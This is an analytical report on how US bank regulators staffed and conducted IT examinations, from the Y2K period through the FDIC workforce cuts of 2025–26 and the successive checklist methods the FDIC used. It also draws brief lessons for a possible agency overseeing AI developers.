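While examiners were checking computer systems for year 2000 problems, banks were moving online. The number of banks, thrifts and credit unions whose websites let customers make transactions almost tripled in the 11 months to February 1999. GAO's *Electronic Banking* (1999) reviewed 81 examinations that covered online banking and found that 36 of the institutions (44 percent) had not completed the steps their supervisors recommended to limit its risks. In 29 cases the bank's auditors did not adequately cover online banking, and in 26 the bank lacked policies and procedures for it. Fifteen banks had not properly evaluated the company supplying the service or had no written contract with it.

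None of the 81 examinations reported a financial loss or security breach. The FDIC had conducted 62 of them, so they were not a representative sample, and the 44 percent figure cannot be applied to banks in general. GAO concluded that the agencies had done too few examinations to know how common such problems were. Officials gave three reasons for the small number: internet banking was new and the agencies were still writing procedures and training examiners, they had few IT specialists, and some had diverted examiners to the year 2000 problem. GAO did not estimate how much each reason mattered.

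The diversion clearly had some cost. The Federal Reserve planned to postpone about 300 routine IT examinations, and the year 2000 work slowed a joint study of companies that sold internet banking services. The NCUA was the only agency with no procedures for examining internet banking, and its three new IT officers were spending most of their time on the year 2000 problem. The other agencies had made different choices about whom to send:

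| Agency | Who examined internet banking | Training |
|---|---|---|
| FDIC | Generalists, who could call in specialists | Had trained nearly all generalists, with a deeper course for specialists and some generalists |
| Federal Reserve | Generalists, who could call in specialists | Expected to finish a first course for generalists by the end of 1999 |
| OTS | Specialists at large or complex thrifts, generalists elsewhere | Expected to finish training generalists by the end of 1999 |
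| OCC | Mostly specialists | None planned for generalists; specialists attended outside seminars and conferences |
| NCUA | No program | IT officers were to write procedures and train examiners later |

The generalists' procedures at the FDIC and the Federal Reserve dealt mainly with planning, internal controls and operating policies. The OCC's specialists also looked at technical safeguards such as firewalls and encryption. An FDIC generalist might therefore notice that a bank's board had never approved its online service, but would probably need help to tell whether its firewall worked. The FDIC's approach let it reach more banks. The FDIC and OTS expected a thorough review at the first examination after a bank went online, while the OCC and the Federal Reserve let examiners decide whether the new service was risky enough to examine closely.

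The gap between the FDIC's 62 examinations and the OCC's eight is weak evidence that using generalists worked better, because the FDIC supervised about twice as many banks and kept a central record of its online banking examinations. The OCC had no such record, so GAO had to match two lists to find any of the OCC's examinations. GAO considered every agency's approach too new to evaluate.

### A quiet New Year

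The date change caused little disruption. Willemssen (2000), in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, told Congress that few of the failures had affected the public. Organizations had used the holiday weekend to find and correct errors before they interfered with business. His evidence came largely from what governments and companies chose to report. The government could not require private companies to disclose every error, and the head of the president's year 2000 council thought that some companies were probably having minor problems without reporting them.

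The quiet outcome does not by itself prove that supervision worked. Banks had their own reasons to fix their systems, and there was no unexamined group of American banks for comparison. Seidman attributed the thrifts' improvement in early 1998 to more examinations, but also to congressional hearings, the agencies' advice, press coverage and consumer awareness. She added that OTS's threat of enforcement that April might have helped. She also said that no other industry had received as much supervisory attention as banks and thrifts, yet Willemssen found that other important sectors reported success too. Those sectors may have had easier problems or faced pressure from someone else.

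The follow-up examinations are better evidence, because nearly all the thrifts rated low in the second round had improved by the time examiners returned. Managers often began the corrections before the examiners had left. This suggests that examinations at least sped up the slower thrifts, although OTS was assessing the results of its own work and some of these thrifts would probably have caught up anyway as the date approached.

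### Why this problem suited a temporary workforce

Supervisors knew what the fault was before they sent examiners to look for it. The same fault could appear at every bank, so one course and one set of questions could prepare hundreds of examiners. The deadline was equally clear, and no bank could negotiate a later one. An agency could justify postponing other work because the emergency would end.

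Banks could also test their repairs in advance. From June 1998 the Federal Reserve let them run transactions with its payment systems as if the date were December 31, 1999, or January 3, 2000. An examiner without much technical training could understand the results, because a payment either went through correctly or did not. Judging a half-finished project was harder. Neither OTS nor the joint guidance defined "substantially complete" testing, so examiners had to compare the work already done with what remained.

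Nobody was trying to make the year 2000 repairs fail, either. Once a bank had corrected and tested a program, it could expect the program to keep handling dates properly unless somebody changed it, whereas an attacker blocked from one route into a bank's network may look for another. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* called the year 2000 problem a major test of the country's ability to protect its computer systems, but cautioned that continuous protection from hostile attacks would involve a much broader range of issues.

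The skills examiners acquired were correspondingly narrow. The Federal Reserve's course taught them about the date problem, the steps banks should take and how to review a bank's project plans. The training could help them examine other large computer projects, but it did not teach them to assess the security of an internet banking system. The agencies had to develop separate courses for that.

This suggests that an agency overseeing AI developers could use a similar temporary workforce for a narrow task, such as confirming that every developer had fixed a known security flaw in software they all used. It could train generalists to check the repairs and keep its specialists for the difficult cases. The approach would work much less well for deciding whether a new model has a dangerous ability. The examiners might not know which ability to look for, a test that failed to find it would not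 prove its absence, and a newer model could soon make their training outdated.

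## How many technical specialists do bank supervisors have, and can they keep them?

Most of the examiners who worked on the year 2000 problem were generalists on temporary assignment. For ordinary IT examinations, the agencies depended on a much smaller permanent staff of specialists. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2015) gives the numbers that four federal agencies reported early that year:

| Agency | Institutions | IT specialists | Institutions per specialist |
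|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | Over 1,500 | 100 | About 15 |
| Federal Reserve | Over 5,500 | Over 85 | About 65 |
| FDIC | Over 4,000 | 60 | About 67 |
| NCUA | Over 6,200 | 56 to 66 | About 94 to 111 |

The last column divides the number of institutions by the number of specialists, but the agencies did not all define "specialist" the same way. The FDIC's 60 were its most highly skilled IT examiners. It had about one specialist for every 21 banks if its 32 IT examination analysts and more than 100 examiners with extra IT training also count. The NCUA's total combines 16 full specialists with 40 to 50 examiners who were IT experts. The Federal Reserve's 5,500 institutions probably include many holding companies, whose banks may have a different supervisor.

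The FDIC clearly had more computer examiners per bank than in 1978, when it authorized one for roughly every 360 banks. The Federal Reserve's staff had grown more slowly, from 73 IT examiners in 1998 to just over 85 in 2015, although banks had moved many of their services onto the internet and mobile phones in between.

These ratios do not show whether an agency had enough specialists. In 2014 the FDIC had 60 top examiners and conducted only 64 examinations of banks whose systems were complex enough to require at least one of them. The examiners could manage that many, even with their work on service providers. Whether the FDIC was short of specialists therefore depends mainly on how much its less expert examiners missed at the other banks.

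### Where the specialists worked

The OCC assigned more than 40 of its 100 specialists full time to its 19 largest banks, or more than two per bank. Another 48 worked in its four districts, helping to examine medium-sized and complex banks. That was about one district specialist for every 31 of the OCC's remaining banks. The OCC might send about 15 IT examiners to one large bank but have only one examiner for several medium-sized and small banks. The Federal Reserve and the NCUA also concentrated their specialists on their largest institutions.

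This makes sense because a large bank runs far more systems than a small one, and its failure would harm more people. Regulators told GAO that generalists with some IT training usually examined low-risk banks that hired outside companies to run their main systems. But GAO reviewed 15 IT examinations from 2013 and found that examiners with little or no IT training had sometimes examined medium-sized and smaller institutions.

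A bank's size is also an imperfect guide to whether criminals will attack it. One security company told GAO that criminals targeted smaller institutions because large banks' systems were harder to break into. Another said that the person responsible for security at a community bank might have several other jobs and too little training. At such a bank, a part-time security manager may be explaining the systems to a generalist examiner, and both may overlook missing safeguards.

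Staff at one medium-sized bank told GAO that an FDIC examiner with IT expertise had reviewed its systems in depth a few years earlier and recommended several improvements. They said these were expensive but had improved the bank's cybersecurity. Regular examiners carried out the later reviews, which the staff found less specific and less useful.

This anecdote is weak evidence because it is one bank's recollection, the specialist may have been unusually good, and later examiners may have had fewer serious weaknesses left to find. A proper test would be to send specialists and generalists to similar banks and compare the weaknesses they find.

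### How an examiner becomes an IT specialist

To become full examiners, new FDIC examiners must earn a commission by completing training, meeting set benchmarks and passing a technical examination. FDIC OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2024) reported that this took about four years, and the 2025 edition reported about three.

Examiners get much of their IT training after they are commissioned. GAO reported in 2015 that every FDIC examiner commissioned since January 2010 had to take four basic IT courses within two years of the commission. An examiner who used all the time allowed would finish them five or six years after joining the agency. By December 2014, a quarter of examiners had completed all four courses, and the rest had completed between one and three.

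Some commissioned examiners then qualify as subject-matter experts through further training and experience in IT. The FDIC has intermediate and advanced IT experts, and the advanced experts examine the most complex banks.

These experts learn to judge a bank before they learn to judge its technology in depth. This should help them explain why a technical weakness matters to the bank's condition, but it means the FDIC needs many years to train each expert. The FDIC's IT examination analysts may be a quicker option. They have specialized IT skills and take part in examinations, but are not qualified to lead them.

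Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Can Enhance Its Approach to the Cybersecurity Supervision* (2025) found that nobody at the Federal Reserve was clearly responsible for deciding what IT training examiners needed. The finding is based on 28 interviews and a review of 19 IT examinations of community banks (those with less than $10 billion in assets) at three regional Reserve Banks.

The commissioning program for the Federal Reserve's community bank examiners includes 46 hours of training on IT risks, just over one working week. Trainees can also practice on real IT examinations, but this is optional, and the amount of practice varied among the three Reserve Banks. Another course, on IT fundamentals, uses case studies of community banks. Generalists from all three Reserve Banks said they had taken it, although only one required it. Some staff worried that the training had too little structure,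 and wanted enough practice to learn every part of an IT examination.

The Federal Reserve had created a network of officials in 2023 to coordinate IT supervision, including training. But it had not made anyone accountable for setting training requirements, and it had no clear expectations for what generalists should learn after earning their commissions. Another financial regulator, which the Federal Reserve OIG did not name, gave its examiners a recommended sequence of IT courses from basic to advanced, with deadlines for the mandatory ones.

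The Federal Reserve Board agreed to assign responsibility for IT training and issue guidance for generalists by December 31, 2026. The inspector general cautioned that the three Reserve Banks were not a representative sample, so other Reserve Banks may have trained their examiners better or worse, but the lack of an official responsible for IT training affected the whole system.

### Retirements and resignations

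The FDIC's most expert IT examiners are also among the closest to retirement. FDIC OIG published these figures and projections in 2024 for the share of each group eligible to retire:

| Group | 2023 | 2024 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced IT experts | 31% | 62% | 69% |
| Intermediate IT experts | 22% | 24% | 31% |
| All non-supervisory examiners | 15% | 19% | 29% |
| All FDIC staff | 23% | 27% | 36% |

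The share of advanced experts eligible to retire doubled in a single year, which suggests there were few of them. The percentages would fit a group of 13 people, of whom 4, then 8, then 9 were eligible, although they would also fit some larger groups. If the group was that small, a few retirements could remove much of the agency's deepest expertise.

The FDIC has found that many employees keep working after they become eligible to retire. In 2025 FDIC OIG reported that 53 percent of advanced IT experts had been eligible in 2024, rather than the projected 62 percent, and that 63 percent would be eligible in 2028. The lower 2024 figure would be an improvement if younger examiners had qualified as experts, but the percentage would also fall if eligible experts had already left.

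The intermediate experts are the most obvious replacements, and far fewer of them are near retirement. In the 2025 figures, 16 percent were eligible to retire in 2024 and 27 percent would be in 2028. The FDIC could rebuild its advanced group by promoting these examiners, if it gave them the necessary training and experience before the older experts left.

The agency has also struggled to keep its newest examiners. In 2023 it reported turnover of 15.4 percent among examiners with two years of training, compared with 4.3 percent among other employees with two years of service. If a class of recruits shrank at that higher rate every year, only about half would remain after four years, roughly when they would earn their commissions. Actual losses may vary from year to year, but the longer training takes, the more recruits the agency is likely to lose before they finish it.

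Resignations among all FDIC examiners rose from 38 in 2020 to 83 in 2021, 85 in 2022 and 100 in 2023. Between January 2018 and January 2023, the FDIC division that conducts most safety examinations lost nearly 200 more people than it recruited, or about 9 percent of its staff.

A lack of money does not fully explain the staff shortage. At the end of 2023, the FDIC division responsible for the largest and most complex banks had a budget for 369 people but employed only 285.

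From 2020 until Signature Bank failed in 2023, 40 percent of the positions for examining large banks in the FDIC's New York office were vacant or filled by temporary staff. The FDIC's own review concluded that vacancies and inadequate skills had made its examiners slower to identify and report the bank's weaknesses. The case shows that a supervisor may go years without permanent staff in important positions, even those for examining large banks. The positions were mainly for financial examiners, so the case does not show that a lack of IT specialists contributed to the failure.

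### Competing with private employers

The OCC has been free of civil service pay limits since 1989, but the banks that supervisors examine also want to hire computer security specialists, and the largest banks have a lot to spend. According to GAO, the head of one major American bank said in October 2014 that it planned to double its $250 million annual computer security budget within five years.

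In surveys of departing FDIC employees, more than 41 percent said they were retiring, about 25.5 percent were resigning for jobs at banks or elsewhere in the private sector, and nearly 16 percent were moving to other federal agencies. The rest gave no reason. The private-sector share is close to the 29 percent of departing FDIC examiners who joined commercial banks in the mid-1970s, although the two figures cover different groups of employees and employers.

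The surveys are limited evidence about pay because they cover all FDIC employees, not just IT examiners, and these categories do not show what salaries people were offered. Higher pay might keep some who leave for private companies. Pay is less likely to explain moves to other government agencies, so working conditions probably matter too.

More than a third of the 2,300 FDIC employees who answered an inspector general's survey said they had experienced or witnessed harassment, though a majority said they felt safe, valued and respected. The FDIC has since created two independent offices to handle complaints. The survey does not establish that harassment drove IT examiners away, but an agency that competes for scarce experts has to treat workplace culture as part of recruiting and keeping them.

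### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the US government began to reduce its workforce. It froze hiring and planned for agencies to hire only one person for every four who left. The FDIC withdrew job offers to bank examiners, and several senators wrote to its inspector general about this in February (FDIC OIG, *FDIC Succession Management and Employee Retention Efforts*, 2025). By mid-March the FDIC had also dismissed about 162 probationary employees, and in April it announced a plan to eliminate about 1,250 positions.

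By January 1, 2026, the FDIC had just over 5,000 employees, down from more than 6,300 a year earlier. According to the 2026 edition of FDIC OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges*, 593 of those who left accepted deferred resignation (a government-wide offer to leave voluntarily), 289 took early retirement or a payment to leave, and the other 481 mostly retired or resigned as usual. The FDIC's 2026 budget fell 16.4 percent, to $2.49 billion, which the agency attributed to the staff cuts, according to regreport.info's *DOGE cuts to FDIC workforce live on in ’26 operating budget* (2025).

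The FDIC thus lost about 20 percent of its staff in one year, similar to the share of examiners the OCC lost in the 1980s. FDIC OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) gives a total of about 5,137 employees, so the workforce may since have stabilized. But these figures do not separate IT examiners from other employees, so they do not show how many technical specialists the FDIC lost.

The loss may well have been at least proportionate, because early retirement offers appeal most to people near the end of their careers, and advanced IT experts were unusually likely to be eligible for ordinary retirement. But the FDIC aimed its early retirement offers and payments at positions it wanted to eliminate, and it could reject applications, so it may have protected its IT specialists.

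The number of banks the FDIC supervised had also fallen, by about 30 percent since 2015, to 2,772 in September 2025. If the agency still had 60 top IT examiners before the cuts and lost a fifth of them, the remaining 48 would have had about 58 banks each, compared with 67 in 2015. A smaller staff therefore does not necessarily mean more banks per specialist. But this hypothetical calculation leaves out the growing complexity of each bank's technology, which could still make the work harder.

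The effects on recruitment will take longer to appear because examiners take three years to train. Any shortfall in hiring in 2025 would reduce the number of newly commissioned examiners in 2028. Another 797 employees, 17 percent of those remaining in February 2026, were eligible to retire that year, so the FDIC could lose more experienced examiners before it can train replacements.

The FDIC said it would have enough examiners to conduct every examination required by law. It also proposed further reductions for 2026, with fewer targeted reviews and fewer dedicated examiners at banks with $10 billion to $30 billion in assets. The legal requirement mainly governs how often the agency examines a bank, so the FDIC could meet it while spending less time on each bank's technology. The number of completed examinations would not reflect that decline in depth.

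The FDIC's inspector general also found that the agency had no central, clearly defined data for planning how to replace and retain staff, and no senior executive sponsoring the effort. The inspector general suspended its audit in June 2025 because the workforce was changing so quickly. In March 2026 it still said the full effect of the restructuring was unknown.

The Federal Reserve also reorganized the unit that oversees banks. PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026) reported in June that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had completed the change. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) described a further plan in October to divide supervision into five regions, each under a single leader. This might help Reserve Banks share IT specialists and agree on training, but the new structure alone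 does not show whether there will be more or fewer specialists to share. The effect of the cuts on IT examiners at the Federal Reserve and the OCC remains unclear, and the FDIC's losses are not a reliable guide to it.

### Specialists, generalists or a shared pool?

By 1999 the agencies differed in how they divided IT work between specialists and generalists, and they still do. At one of the three Reserve Banks that the Federal Reserve OIG reviewed, specialists conduct every IT examination of a community bank. The other two send generalists to low-risk banks and specialists to the rest. The OCC uses specialists at large and complex midsize banks, while its community bank examiners follow separate procedures.

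Specialists can study difficult systems in depth, and those assigned to one bank can learn how its systems fit together. But a corps of specialists is expensive to build, and a few departures can weaken it. Generalists can cover many more banks and are easier to replace. They are a reasonable choice for a bank with simple systems, as long as the agency is right that the systems are simple.

That sorting is based on questionnaires about banks' technology and is not always reliable. At one Reserve Bank, three of the seven questionnaires that evaluators checked were more than a year old when the examination began, and examiners had not always confirmed that the answers were still accurate. A bank might have taken on riskier technology since answering, and a generalist sent to examine it might not recognize the change.

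Agencies can also stretch a small staff by doing less at each bank. The Federal Reserve wrote a shorter version of the InTREx work program, with fewer than half the usual procedures, for banks with simple systems. Its officials told FDIC OIG that they lacked the resources and time for full IT examinations. Using a shorter program may be a sensible way to set priorities, but it makes the initial judgment about a bank's risk even more important.

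The agencies still share the work of examining companies that serve many banks, but each has its own examinations to complete. Of 71 examinations of regional service providers that the FDIC had completed as of March 2023, 53 were late, at least 10 of them by more than three years. The main reason was that the FDIC was short of examiners and had assigned them to bank examinations required by law. Service provider examinations had no comparable legal deadline. A shared pool of examiners therefore probably needs some staff whom the participating agencies cannot call back when they are busy.

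These findings support having bank supervisors assign specialists to complex banks and service providers, and generalists to simple banks, with regular checks that the simple banks are still simple. The findings do not show how many specialists an agency needs, because neither GAO nor the inspectors general compared the faults that differently staffed teams found at similar banks.

The main advantage of generalists is that they can cover thousands of institutions. This would matter much less for frontier AI developers, which are few and all run complex systems, and it suggests that an agency overseeing them should rely mainly on specialists. But the OCC's 2015 staffing of its largest banks, just over two specialists per firm, would be a poor target. At that ratio, an agency overseeing five developers would have about 11 specialists, and losing three could leave it without anyone who understood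 a particular technique.

Such an agency would probably also need to bring in expertise faster than the FDIC turns recruits into advanced IT experts. It could hire people who already understand AI models and pair them with experienced examiners, much as the FDIC does with its IT examination analysts. It should also publish a separate count of its technical staff, so that Congress could see whether a general staffing cut had removed the people hardest to replace.

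## Do checklists or examiners' judgment find more technology risk?

Every IT examination combines written procedures with the examiner's judgment. The FDIC has changed the balance between the two three times since 2002, and its inspector general audited each new method. In 2002 the agency sorted banks into tiers and gave examiners longer work programs for banks with more complex technology. In 2005 it moved to a single program for all banks, which had the bank fill out a questionnaire and gave the examiner wide discretion. In 2016 it adopted InTREx, which requires examiners to complete every procedure.

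The audits show how each method went wrong in practice. But these changes were not strict experiments, because the FDIC did not try both methods on similar banks and compare what they found.

### Four tiers of banks

In November 2002 the FDIC began scoring banks' technology before each examination. A supervisor answered 20 questions about the bank's main processing systems, networks, online banking and other technology, usually after contacting the bank. Each technology the bank used added points, and the total determined how thoroughly examiners had to review it. The lightest set of procedures had the name IT-MERIT, for "Maximum Efficiency, Risk-focused, Institution Targeted". FDIC OIG's *FDIC's Information Technology Examination Program* (2004) describes the tiers and gives their size at the end of 2003:

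| Tier | Score | Typical bank | Procedures | Share of banks | Share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 0–49 | Limited networks and online banking, satisfactory IT ratings | IT-MERIT | 40% | 15% |
| Type II | 0–49 | Similar technology, but with a weak IT rating, in-house programming or processing for other institutions | FDIC general IT work program | 16% | 8% |
| Type III | 50–79 | Networks throughout its operations | General program, plus FFIEC work programs as needed | 40% | 41% |
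| Type IV | 80–130 | Heavy dependence on networks and outside connections | FFIEC work programs, the most thorough | 4% | 36% |

Seventeen of the questions carried 5 points each, and the other three carried 10, 15 and 20, for a maximum score of 130, according to FDIC OIG's *The Division of Supervision and Consumer Protection's Information Technology-Risk Management Program* (2007). A bank that earned points on only nine of the 5-point questions would score 45, which put it in one of the two lowest tiers. Adding one more 5-point technology would bring it to 50 and make it a Type III bank. A single 20-point answer could do the same to a bank with 30 points.

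That one answer could also change who examined the bank. For a Type I bank, the FDIC required only a commissioned examiner who took an annual IT refresher course. For a Type III bank, it called for several courses in networks and security, along with on-the-job training in IT examinations.

Cut-offs in a scoring system matter more when many banks score close to them. The inspector general reviewed the examinations of 21 banks in 2004, and changing one 5-point answer could have moved six of the banks to another tier. Three scored 50, two scored 75 and one scored 80. One of the three banks that scored 50 had $8.9 billion in assets, while the other two had about $100 million each. Supervisors could adjust a score for risks that the questions missed, so they did not have to treat these banks alike. The auditors mostly chose large banks with complex systems, so the sample does not show how many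 banks nationwide were near a cut-off.

### How examiners used the tiers

Examiners had followed FDIC policy in 12 of the 21 examinations. In the other nine, FDIC OIG found that three teams had used the wrong work program, five had used outdated security procedures and three had not adequately documented their work. Two of the nine had two of these problems.

In all three wrong choices, examiners gave a Type IV bank the lighter Type III examination. One of these was the bank that scored exactly 80. Its examiners may have reasonably thought it barely qualified for the top tier, but they recorded no reason for departing from the score. They also spent 412 hours on the examination, the most for any bank in the sample, so a lighter work program did not necessarily mean less work. Examiners gave another bank, which scored 75, the full Type IV examination, and the auditors did not object.

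The worst documentation problem was at a bank with $2.6 billion in assets. The examiner had answered only 25 of the 67 questions in the work program, including 8 of the 37 on support and delivery and none of the 4 on development and acquisition. The examiner seemed to rely heavily on reports from the bank's contracted internal auditor and on a questionnaire that the bank's staff filled in. The examination report still criticized the bank for auditing its systems too rarely, but the auditors who reviewed the examination found no analysis in the files to support that criticism.

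Five teams kept using the FFIEC's 1996 security procedures after it had replaced them, partly because they thought the new ones were not final. FDIC managers said that the old procedures had not caused examiners to miss any important area. The auditors disagreed because the new security booklet contained more than four times as much information, including new or much expanded material on encryption, malicious code and detecting intruders. Examining the five banks again with the new booklet would have tested both claims, but there is no sign that anyone did so.

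Even examiners who used the new procedures had to decide without guidance when to move from the overview level to the in-depth level. Of the seven Type IV banks that received a Type IV examination, only two had an in-depth security review.

The inspector general nevertheless concluded that the program gave reasonable assurance that banks were managing their IT risks. The main recommendation was that supervisors review the planning, fieldwork and records of IT examinations before the agency issued the results. The FDIC agreed to have supervisors approve plans in advance but chose to check only a sample of finished work.

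### The 85-question form

In August 2005 the FDIC replaced this system with the Information Technology-Risk Management Program (IT-RMP). Examiners would focus on whether a bank's managers had an adequate security program and whether auditors had checked it, rather than review the technology broadly. Before each examination, the bank completed a form of 85 questions, most of them yes-or-no, and an executive signed it to attest that it was accurate and complete. Examiners used the form to plan their work.

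IT-RMP gave the bank a rigid checklist but let examiners largely decide what to examine. The FDIC still set some minimum procedures for examiners, such as inspecting the site's physical security and reviewing the bank's risk assessment.

The weakness of this arrangement was that a candid bank could attract more scrutiny than one that overstated its controls. If a bank answered "no" to a question about installing software updates, the examiner had to discuss or verify the answer during the visit, but the examiner had no specific duty to check a "yes". Examiners told FDIC OIG that bankers tended to answer "yes" because they knew "no" might look like a problem.

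The auditors reviewed 12 examinations from early 2006 and found that examiners had used their judgment to make up for some of this weakness. In all 12, the examiners had followed up on some of the "yes" answers. But they had not recorded in the files why they chose those answers, and in six cases the auditors could not tell what the examiners had done to check them.

Follow-up could not fully make up for questions missing from the form, which had none on encryption or on background checks for the people in charge of security. Banks had to report whether they had tested for security weaknesses, when, and who had done the work, but not what the tests had found.

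The auditors recommended replacing some yes-or-no questions with requests for descriptions. For example, a bank would describe how it prevented and detected spyware instead of just confirming that it had an anti-spyware program. This would make it harder for an executive to answer with a reflexive "yes". But an examiner would need more knowledge to judge the description. Of the 45 regional and field staff the auditors interviewed, 16 already worried that less experienced examiners might not know when to ask for more detail.

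Examiners also reached their ratings in different ways. The FDIC no longer required them to give most banks separate ratings for the four components of URSIT. They still worked through the components in 8 of the 12 examinations. In the other 4, they used less structured methods, such as weighing the importance of their findings. None of the 12 files clearly showed how the examiner arrived at the overall rating.

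This made it hard to tell whether banks with similar weaknesses received similar ratings. The share of banks rated 2 in the first half of 2006 ranged from 63 percent in one region to 78 percent in another. The auditors noted that the regions supervised different kinds of banks, so the figures do not prove that examiners were inconsistent.

The old 20-question score kept the same questions and cut-offs but was now used mainly to decide who should examine a bank. Most of its information was also in the new form. Filling in the 20 questions took about an hour per bank, or roughly 757 hours in the first half of 2006. Some examiners thought Type III had become too broad and included banks that did not need an experienced IT examiner.

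### What InTREx changed

InTREx restored much of the structure that IT-RMP had removed. Examiners use their comments on the procedures to rate "decision factors", statements based on the definitions of the URSIT ratings. They then use the decision factors to rate each of the four components. In principle, a reader can trace a bank's rating for support and delivery back to what the examiner saw.

In its 2023 audit, FDIC OIG found that this trail was often incomplete. The auditors chose 10 examinations from 2020, covering all six FDIC regions and all three levels of complexity. Only 1 of the 10 fully complied with InTREx procedures. In 7, examiners had not documented required procedures, including some on security policies, electronic money transfers and vendor oversight. In 4, they had not rated every decision factor, and one of those 4 had no rating for any of the five factors under support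 and delivery.

A missing decision factor could affect a bank's overall rating. One bank had component ratings of 1 and 2 and an overall rating of 1. If assessing the missing factor had worsened one component rating from 1 to 2, the overall rating might also have worsened to 2.

The FDIC reviewed the examinations that the auditors had criticized and agreed with the original ratings in all but one. In that case, it said the evidence could support a lower component rating and a lower overall rating. It concluded that its IT examinations were of high quality and produced accurate ratings. The inspector general replied that even one inaccurate rating in a sample of 10 was significant.

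The FDIC's review suggests that an incomplete form is weak evidence that a rating is wrong. But the reviewers were judging their own agency's work, and a weakness that an examiner had never looked for might not appear in the files. The inspector general did not test for such weaknesses either, because the audit covered whether examiners had followed the procedures, not whether they had found all the risks.

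The checklist sometimes caused problems. In July 2019 the agencies that run InTREx moved its basic cybersecurity items into a separate list of 58, so that managers could more easily see whether examiners had covered them. The FDIC posted the new version but never formally told its examiners. In 2 of the 10 examinations, examiners were still using the old version more than five months later. In 4 of the 10, examiners found cybersecurity weaknesses but did not enter them in the new list. At one of these banks, the examiner had described problems with installing software updates, but the cybersecurity summary that the bank's managers received did not include them.

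A supervisor who read the file before the report went out might have noticed the omission. The inspector general recommended such reviews in 2004, but the FDIC still had no process for them in 2023. It did check samples of completed examinations, but usually to see whether examiners had followed the guidance, not whether their conclusions were right. The Federal Reserve requires a senior person to review the working papers and record having done so. The FDIC agreed to update its instructions on these reviews by the end of 2023.

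### Procedures that fell out of date

Examiners can follow every step of a work program and still miss a risk that its writers did not consider. FDIC OIG found that three of the four main InTREx modules did not reflect current federal guidance. They had no procedures for judging how banks managed supply chain risk, the danger that an attacker will reach a bank through one of its suppliers. An examiner could still have asked about this risk, but InTREx did not include a prompt to do so. In 2020, attackers had hidden malicious code in software from SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, and compromised about 18,000 customers, including financial institutions.

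The committee responsible for InTREx started to update two modules in December 2019 and had not finished by November 2022. FDIC officials blamed the pandemic and the departure of key staff, among other things. In 2023 the committee adopted a goal of reviewing the work programs at least every three years.

By May 2025 it had updated the audit module, but the Federal Reserve OIG reported that the modules on management and on development and acquisition still dated from 2016, and those on support and delivery and on payment systems from 2019. None of the work programs covered banks' use of AI, and the procedures on verifying users' identities still cited guidance that regulators had replaced in 2021.

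Staff told the evaluators that the updates might be slow because several agencies have to agree on them. The same cooperation keeps the agencies' examinations consistent, so faster updates may require somewhat less consistency. The Federal Reserve had already added six questions of its own to the 13 in the shared questionnaire about a bank's technology. It promised to check by September 30, 2026, whether its work programs addressed emerging risks, and to add to them where necessary.

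The work programs' age matters more as the technology changes faster. In a May 2026 speech, Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve said that supervision needed to keep pace with AI, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Prepares New Playbook to Support Bank AI Adoption*. Her example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find security weaknesses in software, which helps both defenders and attackers. Even if the committee kept to a three-year cycle, it could respond to such a model years late. Specialists might notice what was missing, but generalists who rely on the work program may assume that it is complete.

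The FFIEC retired another aging checklist, the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool, on August 31, 2025, and referred banks to newer government and industry frameworks. It had released the tool in 2015 for banks to rate their exposure to attack and the strength of their safeguards. Use was voluntary, but the designers of InTREx drew on the tool for their cybersecurity procedures. The FFIEC no longer has to keep the tool current. But banks may now assess themselves in different ways, so examiners probably need to understand several frameworks and will find it harder to compare one bank with another.

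### The case for each approach

A checklist sets a minimum for what an examiner covers. An examiner who has to record whether a bank has tried to restore its systems from backup is less likely to forget the question or skip it because the bank seems well run. Checklists are particularly useful to generalists, and several examiners told the Federal Reserve's evaluators that InTREx was an effective guide.

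Standard questions also give banks some protection from arbitrary treatment, because a bank can see what examiners ask everyone else and object if they treat it differently. The protection is weaker when supervisors use different lists. The OCC has its own procedures, and the NCUA tried a shortened InTREx in 2020 and dropped it the next year. In a 2022 survey of state agencies, 14 of the 40 that replied used a shortened version for at least some examinations, and another 10 percent did not use InTREx at all.

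Standard records can also reveal problems across many banks. In 2017 the FDIC developed AlphaRex, a program that analyzes the text of examination files. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, security flaws in widely used processors. The FDIC used AlphaRex to identify banks that had trouble installing software updates, and then contacted them. Finding these banks would have been much harder if each examiner had written only about what seemed interesting at a particular bank.

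One argument for judgment is that examiners can assess whether a control is good as well as whether it exists. A bank may truthfully answer on a checklist that it tests its security every year, even though the test covers only its public website. An examiner with some freedom can read the test report, notice the gap and spend an extra day on it. Judgment also lets examiners respond to a new kind of attack before a committee has written a procedure for it, and spend less time on controls that hardly matter at a particular bank.

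The audits do not show which approach finds more weaknesses. They also probably make failures to follow procedures look more important than failures of judgment, since an auditor can easily see a blank answer but may be unable to tell that an examiner asked the wrong question. A better test would have examiners use each approach at the same banks and then compare their findings with the results of simulated attacks. In 2023, the FDIC had no performance measures specific to InTREx, and it only partly agreed when the inspector general recommended creating some.

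Examiners probably need both a short set of required checks and time to pursue whatever else looks wrong. Many of the failures the audits found could have happened with either checklists or examiners' judgment. Agencies let procedures go out of date, examiners did not record why they had departed from them, and nobody reviewed the work before the bank received its rating.

### Narrower grounds for findings

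In 2025 and 2026 federal regulators tried instead to stop examiners from demanding too much over matters that posed little financial danger. They did this mainly through the joint OCC and FDIC rule, which limits formal findings to legal violations and imprudent practices that cause or threaten material financial harm.

Banks had complained for years about inconsistent findings and demands with no clear connection to law or material financial risk, according to the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine's *Regulators Raise the Bar*. The OCC and FDIC received 36 comments on their proposal. One supporter wrote that a high percentage of findings concerned non-financial risks and that bank employees were spending increasing time on examiners' demands. Others expected clearer standards to help banks set priorities and appeal findings. *Bank Supervision*, from the policy institute American Action Forum,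 argued that the rule should reduce overreach by examiners, but that its success would depend on how the agencies applied it.

Some critics worried that examiners would have to wait too long, because once material harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent it. Others said the rule would keep agencies from acting on improbable but very severe dangers, or would encourage banks to improve their financial results by neglecting controls.

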